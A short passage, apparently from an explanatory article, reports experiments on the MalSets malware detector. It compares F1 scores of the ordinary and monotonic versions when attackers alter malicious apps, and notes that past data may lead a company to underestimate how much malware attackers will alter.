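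Retraining on attacks that the company has caught can recover some of the lost performance. In another experiment, Herzog and colleagues altered every malicious app and included the altered apps in the monthly updates. The F1 of the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, or to 30.3% when the attacker also tried to keep apps from being selected for labeling. The monotonic version scored 38.4% without an attack and under both attacks. That was 9.7 points worse than the ordinary version without an attack, but 1.7 or 8.1 points better when every malicious app was altered, depending on the attack.

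A company choosing between detectors has to estimate how much of their malware attackers will alter. Past data may lead it to underestimate this, because attackers have little reason to disguise files that already get through until a new detector catches more of them.
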